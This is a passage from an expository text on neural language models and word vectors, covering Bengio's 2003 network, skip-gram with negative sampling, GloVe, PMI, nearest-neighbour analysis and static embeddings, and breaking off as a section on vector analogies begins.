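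Laurent and colleagues also proved that no set of features fixed in advance works well for every possible grouping of words. With 150 words divided into five concepts, nine-word sentences and 1,000 categories, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training sentence is wrong on more than 98.4% of the rare sentences, averaged over all groupings. This average limits what the result implies for English. The groupings in English are not arbitrary, so vectors made beforehand from English text could still help.

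### One training step

A small example shows how learning about cats changes a prediction about dogs. The model has one context word, no hidden layer and two possible next words, *sleeps* and *begins*. The context vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for *cat*, (0.9, 0.3) for *dog* and (−0.8, 0.9) for *Tuesday*. The output vectors, which serve as the rows of W, are (2, 0) for *sleeps* and (0, 2) for *begins*. A next word's score is the dot product of its output vector with the context vector.

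After *cat*, *sleeps* scores 2.0 and *begins* scores 0.4, so softmax gives *sleeps* a probability of 0.832. Now the network trains on "cat sleeps". The correct probability is 1, so the error for *sleeps* is 1 − 0.832 = 0.168, and the error for *begins* is −0.168. The rule for adjusting an output vector is

new vector = old vector + learning rate × error × context vector

With a learning rate of 0.5, the step adds 0.084 times the *cat* vector to the vector for *sleeps*, which becomes (2.084, 0.017). It subtracts the same amount from the vector for *begins*, which becomes (−0.084, 1.983). The context vectors stay fixed for now.

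| Context word | Dot product with *cat* | Change in score of *sleeps* | P(sleeps) before | P(sleeps) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 1.04 | +0.087 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| *dog* | 0.96 | +0.081 | 0.769 | 0.796 |
| *Tuesday* | −0.62 | −0.052 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Each change in score is 0.084 times the dot product with *cat*. The score for *dog* rises 92% as much as the score for *cat*, even though the sentence the network just trained on did not contain *dog*, and the score for *Tuesday* falls. The changes in probability are not proportional to the dot products. The probability after *dog* rises slightly more than the probability after *cat*, because the probability after *cat* was already closer to 1.

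In a network with more layers, the relevant dot product is between gradients, which list how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of a text. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a training step on one text changes the log-probability of another by the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients, plus a correction for curvature. In the example, the dot product predicts a rise of 0.037 in ln P(sleeps | dog). The actual rise is 0.035, and curvature accounts for the difference.

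Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect of a training step into the similarity between two inputs, the error on the training example and a term that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. In one example, a network that recognises handwritten digits is trained on a picture of a 4. After the step, it also gives the label "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, while its prediction for a picture of a 0 hardly changes. Which inputs count as similar depends on the network's current state, and transfer between similar inputs can make a correct prediction worse.

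### How similar words get similar vectors

In the training step above, *cat* and *dog* already had nearby vectors. Bengio and colleagues started with random vectors, and each of their training steps also adjusted the table rows of the context words. With the example's original numbers, a step on "cat sleeps" would change the vector for *cat* by (+0.168, −0.168), moving it towards the output vector for *sleeps* and away from the one for *begins*. A step on "dog sleeps" would change *dog* by (+0.231, −0.231), in the same direction. A step on "Tuesday begins" would change *Tuesday* by (−0.032, +0.032), in the opposite direction. Words that come before the same words therefore tend to end up with nearby vectors.

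*Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) proves this in simple cases. Using another artificial language of concepts, it shows that equally common words with the same role get exactly the same vector, given enough training data. In a related experiment with 1,200 words, a small network learned nearly identical vectors for the words in each concept and classified all the test sentences correctly.

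Words in a natural language are not equally common. When Laurent and colleagues gave their words more realistic frequencies, the vectors for words in the same concept still pointed the same way, but those for rare words were shorter. With five training sentences per category, accuracy fell to 45%. Rescaling each vector to a standard size (layer normalisation, which is also common in current language models) brought it back to 100%, as did training on 500 sentences per category without rescaling. The task was sorting sentences rather than predicting words, but the result is a reason to expect weaker transfer for rare words, which need it most.

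*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses the output vectors of models trained to predict the next word. It starts from a matrix that records which words follow which contexts in the training text. Training never constructs this matrix, but in the paper's analysis the learned vectors approximately reproduce its main patterns, so words that follow similar contexts get similar vectors. The analysis assumes the model can give each context any vector, which ignores the constraints of a real network's layers.

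### The experiments of 2000 and 2003

Bengio and colleagues tested the network on two collections. The Brown corpus is a mixture of American texts, of which they used 800,000 words for training. The other was about 14 million words of Associated Press (AP) news. They merged the rare words in Brown into one symbol, which left a vocabulary of 16,383. These were the test perplexities:

| Model | Brown | AP News |
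|---|---|---|
| Network mixed with a 3-gram model | 252 | 109 |
| Best network on its own | 268 | not given |
| Best class-based model | 312 | not given |
| Best Kneser-Ney model | 321 | 117 |
| Interpolated 3-gram model | 336 | 132 |

On Brown, the mixture's perplexity was 19% lower than the best count model's, and the network's alone was 14% lower. On AP News, the mixture's perplexity was only 7% lower. The larger training text may explain the smaller gap, since word classes also helped less with more text, but the network had also made only five passes through the news and showed no sign of overfitting yet.

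Longer contexts helped the network on Brown. In one pair of runs, going from two context words to four lowered its perplexity from 293 to 279, while Kneser-Ney improved only from 323 to 321 and the class-based model stayed at 312. On the larger AP collection, the same change did help Kneser-Ney, which improved from 127 to 117. The network's advantage was being able to use longer contexts with little text. In the 2000 experiments on Brown, one version of the network improved from 302 with one context word to 281 with five, but only to 279 with eight.

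These figures don't separate seen from unseen contexts, so a lower perplexity could come from transfer between similar words or from better predictions in contexts that had occurred before. Two comparisons on Brown are more informative about the vectors. A network with no hidden layer had a perplexity of 310, lower than Kneser-Ney's 321, even though it only added up contributions from the context vectors. Adding a hidden layer of 50 values lowered the perplexity to 268.

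The other comparison, from the 2000 paper, tested whether the network had to learn its own vectors. Bengio and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in about 9,000 frequent contexts and compressed the counts to 30 numbers per word. When they kept these vectors fixed, perplexity was 345.8, hardly better than the 3-gram model's 348. When training could change the vectors along with the other weights, perplexity was 265. Starting training from the count vectors instead of random ones improved perplexity by less than 0.3%. This was only one way to make count vectors, apparently from plain frequencies, so the result does not show that all vectors made in advance would fail.

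### Why mixing with counts helped

Mixing the network with the 3-gram model lowered perplexity in every comparison on Brown, even though the 3-gram model was much worse on its own. The mixture averages the two models' probabilities for each word. For example, two models might each have a perplexity of 100 on a two-word text. If both give each word a probability of 0.01, averaging changes nothing. If one gives the words 0.1 and 0.001 and the other gives them 0.001 and 0.1, the average is 0.0505 for each word, and perplexity falls to about 20.

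The perplexity of an equal mixture of two models is never above the geometric mean of their separate perplexities. The network in the best mixture has a perplexity of 276 alone and the 3-gram model has 336, so the limit for their mixture is 305. Its actual perplexity is 252, far below that limit, so the two models must often have given low probabilities to different words. Bengio and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

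The perplexities don't show which words these were. Counts are probably more precise for fixed sequences such as *San Francisco*, where a network may give some probability to other places, while the network probably does better where a 3-gram model has to shorten the context. Liu and colleagues improved GPT-2 and Llama-2 by adding ∞-gram counts, which suggests that exact matches are still useful for much larger networks. But the gain is sometimes small, as in the 2000 experiments on Brown, where mixing lowered perplexity only from 265 to 258.

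### From a fixed window to the transformer

The 2003 network uses only the last few words. Recurrent networks such as Elman's remove this limit by carrying forward a running summary of the earlier text. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, adds learned controls over what the summary keeps and drops. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of most current language models. At each position, it computes weighted averages of information from the earlier positions instead of keeping a running summary, and the weights depend on what the text contains at those positions.

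Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, describe what these designs have in common. All of them look up a vector for each preceding token, combine the vectors into one and use softmax to predict the next token. To find out how much the 2003 design had suffered from old hardware and training methods, they rebuilt it and tested it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

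| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2003 design at about its original size | 216 |
| 2003 design with 221 million parameters | 128 |
| Rebuilt version with 16 layers and 148 million parameters | 31.7 |
| Transformer with 148 million parameters | 25.0 |

The rebuilt version included a summary of more distant tokens. Without that summary, its perplexity was 41.9. Most of the improvement over the original came from making the model deeper and larger and using better training methods. These changes kept the basic idea of predicting from joined word vectors.

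With fewer than 20 tokens of context and no summary of more distant tokens, the rebuilt network did better than the transformer. With longer contexts, its perplexity levelled off while the transformer's kept falling. Sun and Iyyer also tested both models on passages whose last word is predictable only from distant context. The transformer got 30.6% of these words right and the rebuilt network 0.4%, compared with 35.8% and 30.5% on ordinary passages. The transformer's main advantage was therefore in using distant context.

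A transformer still begins with a learned table of vectors. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes how tokens with related meanings form clusters in this table, as similar words were meant to do in table C. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that their network had a problem with words that have several meanings, because it gave each word only one vector. *Bank* had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place that holds money. A transformer's later layers help with this by computing vectors that depend on the surrounding words.

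### When transfer misleads

Transfer helps when two words are alike in the way that matters for the prediction. Opposites are the standard example of words that may not be alike in that way. *Hot* and *cold* occur in much the same sentences, so they get similar vectors. This suits many predictions, since both words can come before *water* or *weather*, but it is a problem when the next word depends on the difference between them.

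Suppose *hot* has the vector (1, 0.1), *cold* has (1, −0.1), and the only possible next words are *summer* and *winter*. The dot product of *hot* with itself is 1.01, and with *cold* it is 0.99. By the rule for a training step, learning "hot summer" raises the score of *summer* after *cold* 98% as much as after *hot*. Learning "cold winter" then undoes nearly all of the change, leaving only a small difference between the scores after *hot* and after *cold*.

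The network can still learn the distinction. To give *summer* a probability of 0.88 after *hot* and 0.12 after *cold*, it needs output vectors for *summer* and *winter* that differ by 20 in the second number. If the context vectors were (1, 1) and (1, −1), a difference of 2 would be enough. Nearby vectors therefore slow learning of the distinction, and a penalty on large weights makes it even harder. Training can also move *hot* and *cold* apart, but only if the text contains enough cases where the difference matters.

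Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found words with opposite meanings close together in a widely used set of word vectors. The word closest to *east* was *west*, and the five closest to *expensive* included *cheaper* and *inexpensive*. They were working on a program that tracks what a user wants from a restaurant guide, where confusing these words is a serious mistake. They used dictionaries of synonyms and opposites to pull the vectors of synonyms together and push those of opposites apart.

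This program scored 68.6% on restaurant conversations without any vectors, 72.5% with rephrasings found using the original vectors, and 73.4% with rephrasings found using the corrected ones. Even with the original vectors, linking words like *pricey* and *expensive* helped more than false synonyms hurt, at least after the researchers had tuned how close two words had to be to count as rephrasings.

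*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that closeness alone fails to separate opposites from synonyms, whatever the size of the model. But the vectors do contain information about the difference. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) took directions defined by pairs of opposites, such as *kind* and *cruel*, and found that words' positions along them correlate highly with human ratings. Opposites can be close overall and still differ clearly along one direction, and later layers can use that difference. The directions overlap, though, so when Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a token along one, its position on others also changed, in proportion to the directions' cosine similarity.

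Names cause a similar problem, because many of them fit the same sentences and only one is correct. *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) gives the example of a system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway". Older systems rarely did this, because they used only translations they had observed for that word. Arthur and colleagues added word-for-word translation probabilities to the neural system's scores. The share of rare words it translated correctly rose from 17% to 50% on a collection of travel phrases, and from 17.7% to 19.3% on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues did when they mixed in the 3-gram model, because both methods use exact records to correct a network that generalises too freely.

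Whole contexts can also be too similar. Ren trained language models on pairs of questions and answers and tracked the probability they assigned to one question's answer when given a different question. This probability kept rising throughout training, although the answer did not fit. Ren suggests that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model reuses a phrase that was correct in a similar context. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a related error. When two statements share most of their words, a model may answer a question about the rarer one with the ending of the more common one.

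Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this kind of spread with 1,320 short texts. After training on one that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to use *vermilion* for human skin, sand and polluted water. The effect was much weaker in contexts unrelated to colour, as expected if it depends on similarity. The spread could be predicted from the probability the model gave a text's key word before training, and occurred mainly when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000. This broadly fits the rule for a training step, since the weights have to change more to make an improbable word probable. Two remedies reduced the unwanted spread by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the new text. One rewrote the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually, and the other discarded the largest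 changes to the weights.

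## Training word vectors and reading their neighbours

Nearly all of the 2003 network's computing time went to scoring every word in the vocabulary, because softmax needs all the scores to produce next-word probabilities. Someone who only wants the vectors can give up those probabilities and train a much simpler model. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) describe a way to train one such model, skip-gram, on more than 100 billion words in a day using a single machine. They released the code as word2vec, a program that produces a table of static vectors. Predicting the next word from these vectors requires a further model.

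### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors. Training uses the word vector when it is looking at that word, and the context vector when the word is near the one it is looking at. (Context vectors are static too, unlike the contextual vectors that a transformer computes.) The vectors start out random, and training repeats these steps for each word in the text:

1. Pair the word with every other word within a few positions. With a window of two words on either side, *cat* in "the old cat sleeps all day" forms pairs with *the*, *old*, *sleeps* and *all*.
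2. For each of these real pairs, draw k random words from the vocabulary, called negatives, and pair *cat* with them as well.
3. Estimate for each pair how likely it is to be real. The estimate is σ(w · c), where w is the word vector, c is the context vector and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the vectors so that the estimate rises for the real pair and falls for the negatives.

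The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −ln σ(w · c) − ln σ(−w · n₁) − ... − ln σ(−w · n_k)

where n₁ to n_k are the context vectors of the negatives. Reducing it pulls the word vector towards c and pushes it away from the negatives:

new w = old w + learning rate × [ (1 − σ(w · c)) × c − σ(w · n₁) × n₁ − ... − σ(w · n_k) × n_k ]

The context vectors also move, with c moving towards w and the negatives moving away from it. For a real pair, w and c move towards each other more when the model gives the pair a low probability, and less as that probability approaches 1.

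Suppose *cat* has the word vector (1.0, 0.2), *sleeps* has the context vector (0.5, 0.5), and the only negative example is *tax*, with the context vector (0.5, −1.0). The dot products with *cat* are 0.6 and 0.3, so the model gives *cat–sleeps* a probability of 0.65 and *cat–tax* 0.57. After one training step that updates all three vectors with a learning rate of 0.5, the vector for *cat* is (0.94, 0.58), and the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.40.

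The word vectors of *cat* and *dog* become similar because training moves both towards the context vectors of *sleeps*, *fur* and *vet*, although no step compares the two words directly. This explanation is an intuition, and Levy and Goldberg, whose analysis of skip-gram is discussed below, knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words a high dot product.

Negative sampling replaced a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which would have required scoring 100,000 to 10 million words for each training pair. Another shortcut, hierarchical softmax, arranges the vocabulary as a tree and predicts a word through a series of two-way choices, about 20 for a vocabulary of 692,000. Unlike hierarchical softmax, negative sampling does not produce proper probabilities, but Mikolov and colleagues could accept this because they only wanted good vectors.

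"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" recommends 5 to 20 negatives per pair for small training texts and 2 to 5 for large ones. Word2vec draws a negative with a probability proportional to its count raised to the power 3/4, which worked better than using the plain counts. A word 100 times as common as another is about 32 times as likely to be drawn. Word2vec also discards many occurrences of very common words, because almost every word occurs near *the*. It keeps each occurrence of a word with probability √(t/f), where f is the word's frequency as a fraction of the text and t is usually about 0.00001. If *the* makes up 5% of a text, about 1.4% of its occurrences remain. With five negatives per pair, discarding common words cut the training time on a billion words of news from 38 minutes to 14.

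### CBOW and GloVe

The word2vec program includes a second method, CBOW (continuous bag of words), which reverses the prediction. Skip-gram uses *cat* to predict each surrounding word separately, while CBOW adds up the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the sum to predict *cat*. The sum ignores word order, unlike the joined vectors in the 2003 network, but each prediction still depends on all the surrounding words together.

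GloVe, short for "global vectors", counts first and fits vectors afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, point out that skip-gram processes the same pairs again and again as it moves through the text. Their program goes through the text once and records how often each pair of words co-occurs, counting a pair d positions apart as 1/d of an occurrence. It then looks for vectors that satisfy

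w · c + b(w) + b(c) ≈ ln X(w, c)

where X(w, c) is the co-occurrence count and the two b terms are learned constants, one for the word and one for the context word, which can absorb how common each is. The loss is the squared error, multiplied by a weight of (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for higher ones. A pair that occurred once therefore has about 3% of the weight of a pair that occurred 100 times. Pairs that never occurred have no weight, so GloVe skips them, whereas skip-gram uses such pairs as negatives.

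Ratios of co-occurrence probabilities separate informative context words from the rest better than the probabilities themselves do. In 6 billion words of text, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was about 12 times as likely to occur near *steam* as near *ice*. For *water* and *fashion*, the ratio was close to 1. The model uses the logarithm because it turns a ratio into a difference, which vectors can represent by subtraction.

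Counting the pairs in those 6 billion words took about 85 minutes. Each training pass over the counts took 14 minutes on 32 processor cores, and the 300-number vectors needed 100 passes. The published vector for a word is the sum of its word vector and its context vector.

### What the dot products converge to

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling is computing. Let x be the dot product of one word vector and one context vector. If the text contains N pairs in total, the pair occurs C(w, c) times, and random drawing produces it as a negative about k × C(w) × C(c)/N times. The part of the total loss that depends on x is therefore

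−C(w, c) × ln σ(x) − k × [C(w) × C(c)/N] × ln σ(−x)

Setting the slope to zero gives the value of x with the smallest loss:

e^x = C(w, c) × N / [k × C(w) × C(c)]

and so

w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

Suppose chance predicts that a pair of words will occur 20 times, but it occurs 100 times. Its PMI is ln(100/20) = ln 5. With k = 5, the pair also appears about 5 × 20 = 100 times as a negative, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 1/2. This corresponds to a dot product of ln 5 − ln 5 = 0, so two words can have a dot product of 0 even when they occur together five times as often as chance predicts.

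The formula holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions (numbers per vector) for every dot product to take its best value independently, which in practice they never do. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. With k = 5, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the loss by 39% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. The derivation also assumes that negatives are drawn in proportion to word frequency, though raising the frequencies to the 3/4 power changes only the context word's frequency term in the formula. For a pair that never occurs, the PMI is minus infinity, which the dot product of two finite vectors cannot equal.

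When there are too few dimensions, some dot products will have errors. The loss gives more weight to common pairs, so the errors fall mostly on rare ones. Older count methods instead build a table of PMI values and compress it with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest table that a given number of dimensions can produce, weighting errors in all cells equally. Before compressing the table, most researchers replace its negative values with 0, which gives positive PMI.

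### A controlled comparison

Baroni and colleagues (2014) found that vectors trained by prediction were consistently better than vectors made from counts. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) suspected that this difference came more from the settings than from the methods. The word2vec program discards common words, smooths the frequencies of negative samples and gives nearer words more weight, but the count methods had been run without most of these refinements.

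Levy and colleagues adapted the refinements to the count methods and made 672 sets of vectors from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. In six of their tests, people had rated how similar or related pairs of words were, and the score was the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarities. These are the averages over the six tests, with a window of two words on either side:

| Method | Refinements off | Tuned settings |
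|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | 0.553 | 0.611 |
| Positive PMI compressed by SVD | 0.612 | 0.633 |
| Skip-gram | 0.585 | 0.630 |
| GloVe | 0.532 | 0.573 |

The researchers chose the tuned settings on one half of each test and scored them on the other half. Tuning changed every count in the table by more than the near-zero gap between skip-gram and compressed PMI. With word2vec's default settings, CBOW did not come first in any of the six tests, and preliminary experiments with other settings showed similar trends. GloVe came last, although Pennington and colleagues had reported that it beat word2vec. Their comparison used the same text and training time for both, but left most of word2vec's other settings at their defaults. Skip-gram kept a clear lead only on grammatical analogies such as *good* : *best* :: *smart* : *smartest*.

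So prediction and counting extract largely the same information, but the details of the counting matter a great deal. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) compressed plain PMI, including its negative values, and got a correlation of only 0.221 on a standard similarity test, compared with 0.690 for positive PMI and 0.698 for word2vec. Word pairs that rarely or never occur together have very large negative PMI values, and the compression uses most of its dimensions to fit them.

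Skip-gram is also more practical for large texts. When Levy and colleagues moved to a corpus of 10.5 billion words, the count methods needed too much memory, while skip-gram trained in about half a day.

### What training learns first

Levy and Goldberg's formula leaves open which approximation a model reaches with, say, 200 dimensions. Karkada and colleagues answer this for a close relative of word2vec. They simplified the loss to an approximation that is accurate when dot products are small, gave each word a single vector for both roles, and chose weights that stop common pairs from dominating. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as possible:

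M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] / [½ × (P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j))]

P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur together, and P(i) × P(j) is how often chance predicts they will. M and PMI are both 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts. For a pair that occurs twice as often, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. For one that occurs five times as often, M is 1.33 and PMI is 1.61. The important difference is for pairs that never occur together, which have an M of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity.

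The model learns the leading eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when M is multiplied by it. The scale factor, called the eigenvalue, measures how much of M the eigenvector accounts for.

In an example table for *cat*, *dog*, *tax* and *budget*, each word has a value of 1.2 with itself, 0.8 with its partner and −1 with the two words from the other topic. The strongest pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from finance and has an eigenvalue of 4. Two weaker patterns each have an eigenvalue of 0.4. One separates *cat* from *dog*, and the other separates *tax* from *budget*.

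Training that starts from very small vectors picks up these patterns in order of strength. Each one stays near zero for a while, grows quickly and then levels off. The time this takes is about

(1/λ) × ln(λ/s²)

where λ is the eigenvalue and s² is the pattern's small initial strength. If s² is 0.0001, the topic pattern takes 2.6 units of time and the weaker patterns take 20.7. For most of the training, then, *cat* and *dog* have almost the same vector, and the model distinguishes them only later. If the vectors had a single dimension, it never would. A limited number of dimensions forces the model to keep what words have in common and drop some of what separates them, which is useful for carrying predictions from one word to another but loses detail.

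Karkada and colleagues trained both models on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 dimensions. To interpret a direction, they listed the words closest to it:

| Direction in word2vec | Closest words include |
|---|---|
| 1 | *jones*, *scott*, *gary*, *frank* |
| 2 | *government*, *council*, *national*, *established* |
| 3 | *adjacent*, *located*, *built*, *surface* |
| 11 | *combat*, *enemy*, *offensive*, *deployed* |
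| 100 | *il*, *northern*, *di*, *worker* |

The first three directions seem to represent biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. The hundredth has no obvious theme. A collection of recipes or court judgments would presumably give different directions.

The simplified model's directions closely matched word2vec's, and it scored 0.682 on the similarity test, against 0.698 for word2vec. In word2vec, the patterns mix a little during training instead of appearing strictly one at a time. The theory does not cover separate word and context vectors, and the experiments did not include GloVe.

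A follow-up shows how a word's vector depends on the rest of the vocabulary. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. When they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the circle remained in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions, because many other words also depend on the time of year. *July* and *August* can get similar vectors from their associations with words such as *heat* and *beach*, even if they never occur together.

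### Nearest neighbours

The usual way to inspect a set of vectors is to pick a word, compute its cosine similarity with every other word and list the words that score highest. The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes the GloVe vectors, gives this list for *frog*: *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard*, *eleutherodactylus*. The four unfamiliar words are scientific names of groups of frogs. GloVe derives these similarities only from the words that surround each name in its training text.

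Mikolov and colleagues published neighbours for some less common words. Their skip-gram vectors came from about 30 billion words, with frequent phrases treated as single words. For comparison, they looked up the same words in a set of vectors that Collobert and Weston had trained earlier:

| Word | Collobert and Weston | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| *graffiti* | *cheesecake*, *gossip*, *dioramas* | *spray paint*, *grafitti*, *taggers* |
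| *capitulate* | *abdicate*, *accede*, *rearm* | *capitulation*, *capitulated*, *capitulating* |
| *ninjutsu* | *reiki*, *kohona*, *karate* | *ninja*, *martial arts*, *swordsmanship* |
| *Redmond* | *conyers*, *lubbock*, *keene* | *Redmond Wash.*, *Redmond Washington*, *Microsoft* |

The skip-gram lists look better, which Mikolov and colleagues attribute partly to training on two to three orders of magnitude more text than earlier work typically used. The lists also show different kinds of similarity. *Abdicate* and *accede* can grammatically replace *capitulate* in a sentence, but *capitulation* cannot. *Lubbock* and *Keene* are towns, like Redmond, and fit the same sentences, whereas *Microsoft* is a company based in Redmond.

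Levy and colleagues distinguish words that occur in similar surroundings, and so can replace each other, from words that occur near each other. When predicting the next word, a language model can usefully apply what it has learned about *Redmond* to *Lubbock*, since similar words follow both, but different words follow *Microsoft*. Comparing word vectors with word vectors mainly measures how similar the words' surroundings are. When a method adds each word's two vectors together, as GloVe does, the cosine reflects both relations, so a word's neighbours can include associated words as well as substitutes.

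### Window, dimensions and training text

Narrow windows favour neighbours with the same grammatical role, while wide windows favour neighbours from the same topic. With one word on either side, *sleeps* and *walks* share many contexts because both follow nouns and come before words like *quietly*. With ten words on either side, *cat* also shares contexts with *vet* and *litter* because they occur in the same passages.

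Window size has a modest measured effect. When Levy and colleagues widened the window from two words to ten, skip-gram's correlation with human ratings of relatedness rose from 0.675 to 0.700. On SimLex-999, a test of strict similarity on which *coffee* and *cup* should score low, it fell from 0.433 to 0.422. GloVe's scores moved in the same directions. Pennington and colleagues found a similar split in analogy questions. Narrow windows, and windows that include only the preceding words, did better on grammar, while wide windows did better on meaning. Other settings can also change the effective window size. For example, word2vec removes common words before it forms pairs, so a window of five words can reach well beyond five positions in the original text.

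Adding dimensions improves word vectors, but the gains shrink. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and news. On a test of 3,000 word pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.637 with 50 dimensions, 0.672 with 100, 0.688 with 200 and 0.690 with 300.

More text has a less predictable effect. In the 2014 experiments, increasing the training text from 6 billion to 42 billion words raised GloVe's correlation on a test of rare words from 0.38 to 0.48. But when Carlson and colleagues trained on 220 billion words, mostly from websites and Reddit, the correlation on the 3,000 pairs was 0.651, lower than with the much smaller collection of Wikipedia and news. Levy and colleagues found that, on three of six similarity tests, careful tuning improved results more than training on seven times as much text did.

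The age of the training text also matters. The 2014 GloVe vectors have no entry for *covid*. Carlson and colleagues compared old and new vectors as input to a program that finds names of people, places and organisations. On news from 2023, switching to the new vectors raised a combined measure of precision and completeness from 82.1 to 84.6 with 50 dimensions, but only from 84.5 to 84.9 with 300. The new vectors did slightly worse on the older similarity tests, so which set is better depends on the text a user wants to process.

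### What neighbour lists get wrong

Opposites such as *east* and *west* are often near neighbours, as in the restaurant-guide experiments. The Stanford NLP Group notes that *man* and *woman* are similar because both refer to people, but are also commonly treated as opposites. A single cosine cannot express both facts, although the difference between the vectors can contain more information.

The Stanford NLP Group reports that the numbers in GloVe vectors show long-range trends that follow word frequency and are unlikely to have a linguistic cause. The group knows of no training method that avoids these trends. Two words can therefore be neighbours partly because they are about equally common.

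PMI is also biased towards rare words. Suppose a misspelling occurs once in a huge text, next to *cat*, and *cat* makes up one word in 10,000. The pair occurs 10,000 times as often as chance predicts, so it gets a PMI of 9.2 from a single typing error. Smoothing the context frequencies with the 3/4 power reduces this bias, and Levy and colleagues found that it raised positive PMI's test scores by more than three percentage points on average. Another remedy is to drop the rarest words. Carlson and colleagues kept only words that occurred at least 20 times in their Wikipedia and news collection, which still left almost 1.3 million.

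A word has a single static vector for all its meanings. Suppose 80% of the occurrences of *bank* concern money and 20% concern rivers. *Loan* occurs 20 times as often as chance predicts near the money sense and half as often as chance predicts near the river sense. For *river*, these figures are reversed. For *bank* as a whole, *loan* occurs 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 16.1 times as often as chance predicts, and *river* 4.4 times. The vector reflects both senses, but its neighbours will mostly be words like *lender* and may not include *shore*.

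**Changes between runs.** Training starts from random vectors, and skip-gram also draws its negatives at random, so two runs on the same text give different numbers. Much of this difference is harmless, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product and cosine unchanged. The seventh number in a vector therefore has no fixed meaning from one run to the next. But the cosines also differ slightly between runs, which can reorder nearly tied neighbours or drop a word from a short list. Carlson and colleagues fixed the random seeds for their vectors and published them, which makes a run easier to repeat but does not make its neighbours more correct.

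Rare words have the least certain positions, because adding or removing a few training sentences can move them. A method called GloVe-V, which Carlson and colleagues used to choose their vocabulary, estimates this uncertainty for each word.

### Static vectors in 2025 and 2026

Transformers represent whole sentences better, but static vectors are still useful when speed or limited computing power matters most. A program only has to look up each word's vector and average them. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes large models as too computationally demanding for smartphones and for collections of billions of sentences, and suggests this approach for both. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) uses a similar lookup to serve text representations in under 5 milliseconds. Averaging ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector.

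Many newer static vectors come from transformers instead of directly from text. *StaRSE* (2026), which builds a small static model for Russian sentences, reviews several ways to make them. WordLlama reuses the table of input vectors from the Llama language models. Model2Vec derives a table from a model trained to represent sentences, and one of its versions is only 32 megabytes. Wada and colleagues run a transformer on many sentences that contain a word and average the contextual vectors it computes for that word.

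Carlson and colleagues also recommend static vectors for languages and subjects with little data, and for research that needs representations people can interpret. Transformers contain static vectors too. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) grouped these vectors by similarity, inspected the groups by hand, and found that the vectors contain a wide range of information about word meaning before the model's later layers take the surrounding words into account.

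## Solving analogies by adding and subtracting vectors

Researchers usually use analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", to test whether equal relations give equal vector differences. They call the difference between the vectors of two related words an offset. If the offset from *man* to *woman* is about the same as the offset from *king* to *queen*, adding the first offset to the vector for *king* gives approximately the vector for *queen*, which is the answer.

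### Analogies between animals

Psychologists used this arithmetic forty years before word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, started from Nancy Henley's map of 30 mammals. Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair was, from 0 (identical) to 10 (maximally different), and a program then placed more different animals farther apart. Three dimensions fit the ratings reasonably well and roughly represented size, ferocity and similarity to humans.

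To answer "A is to B as C is to what?", the theory starts at C and moves as far, and in the same direction, as from A to B. This gives an ideal point:

I = C + B − A

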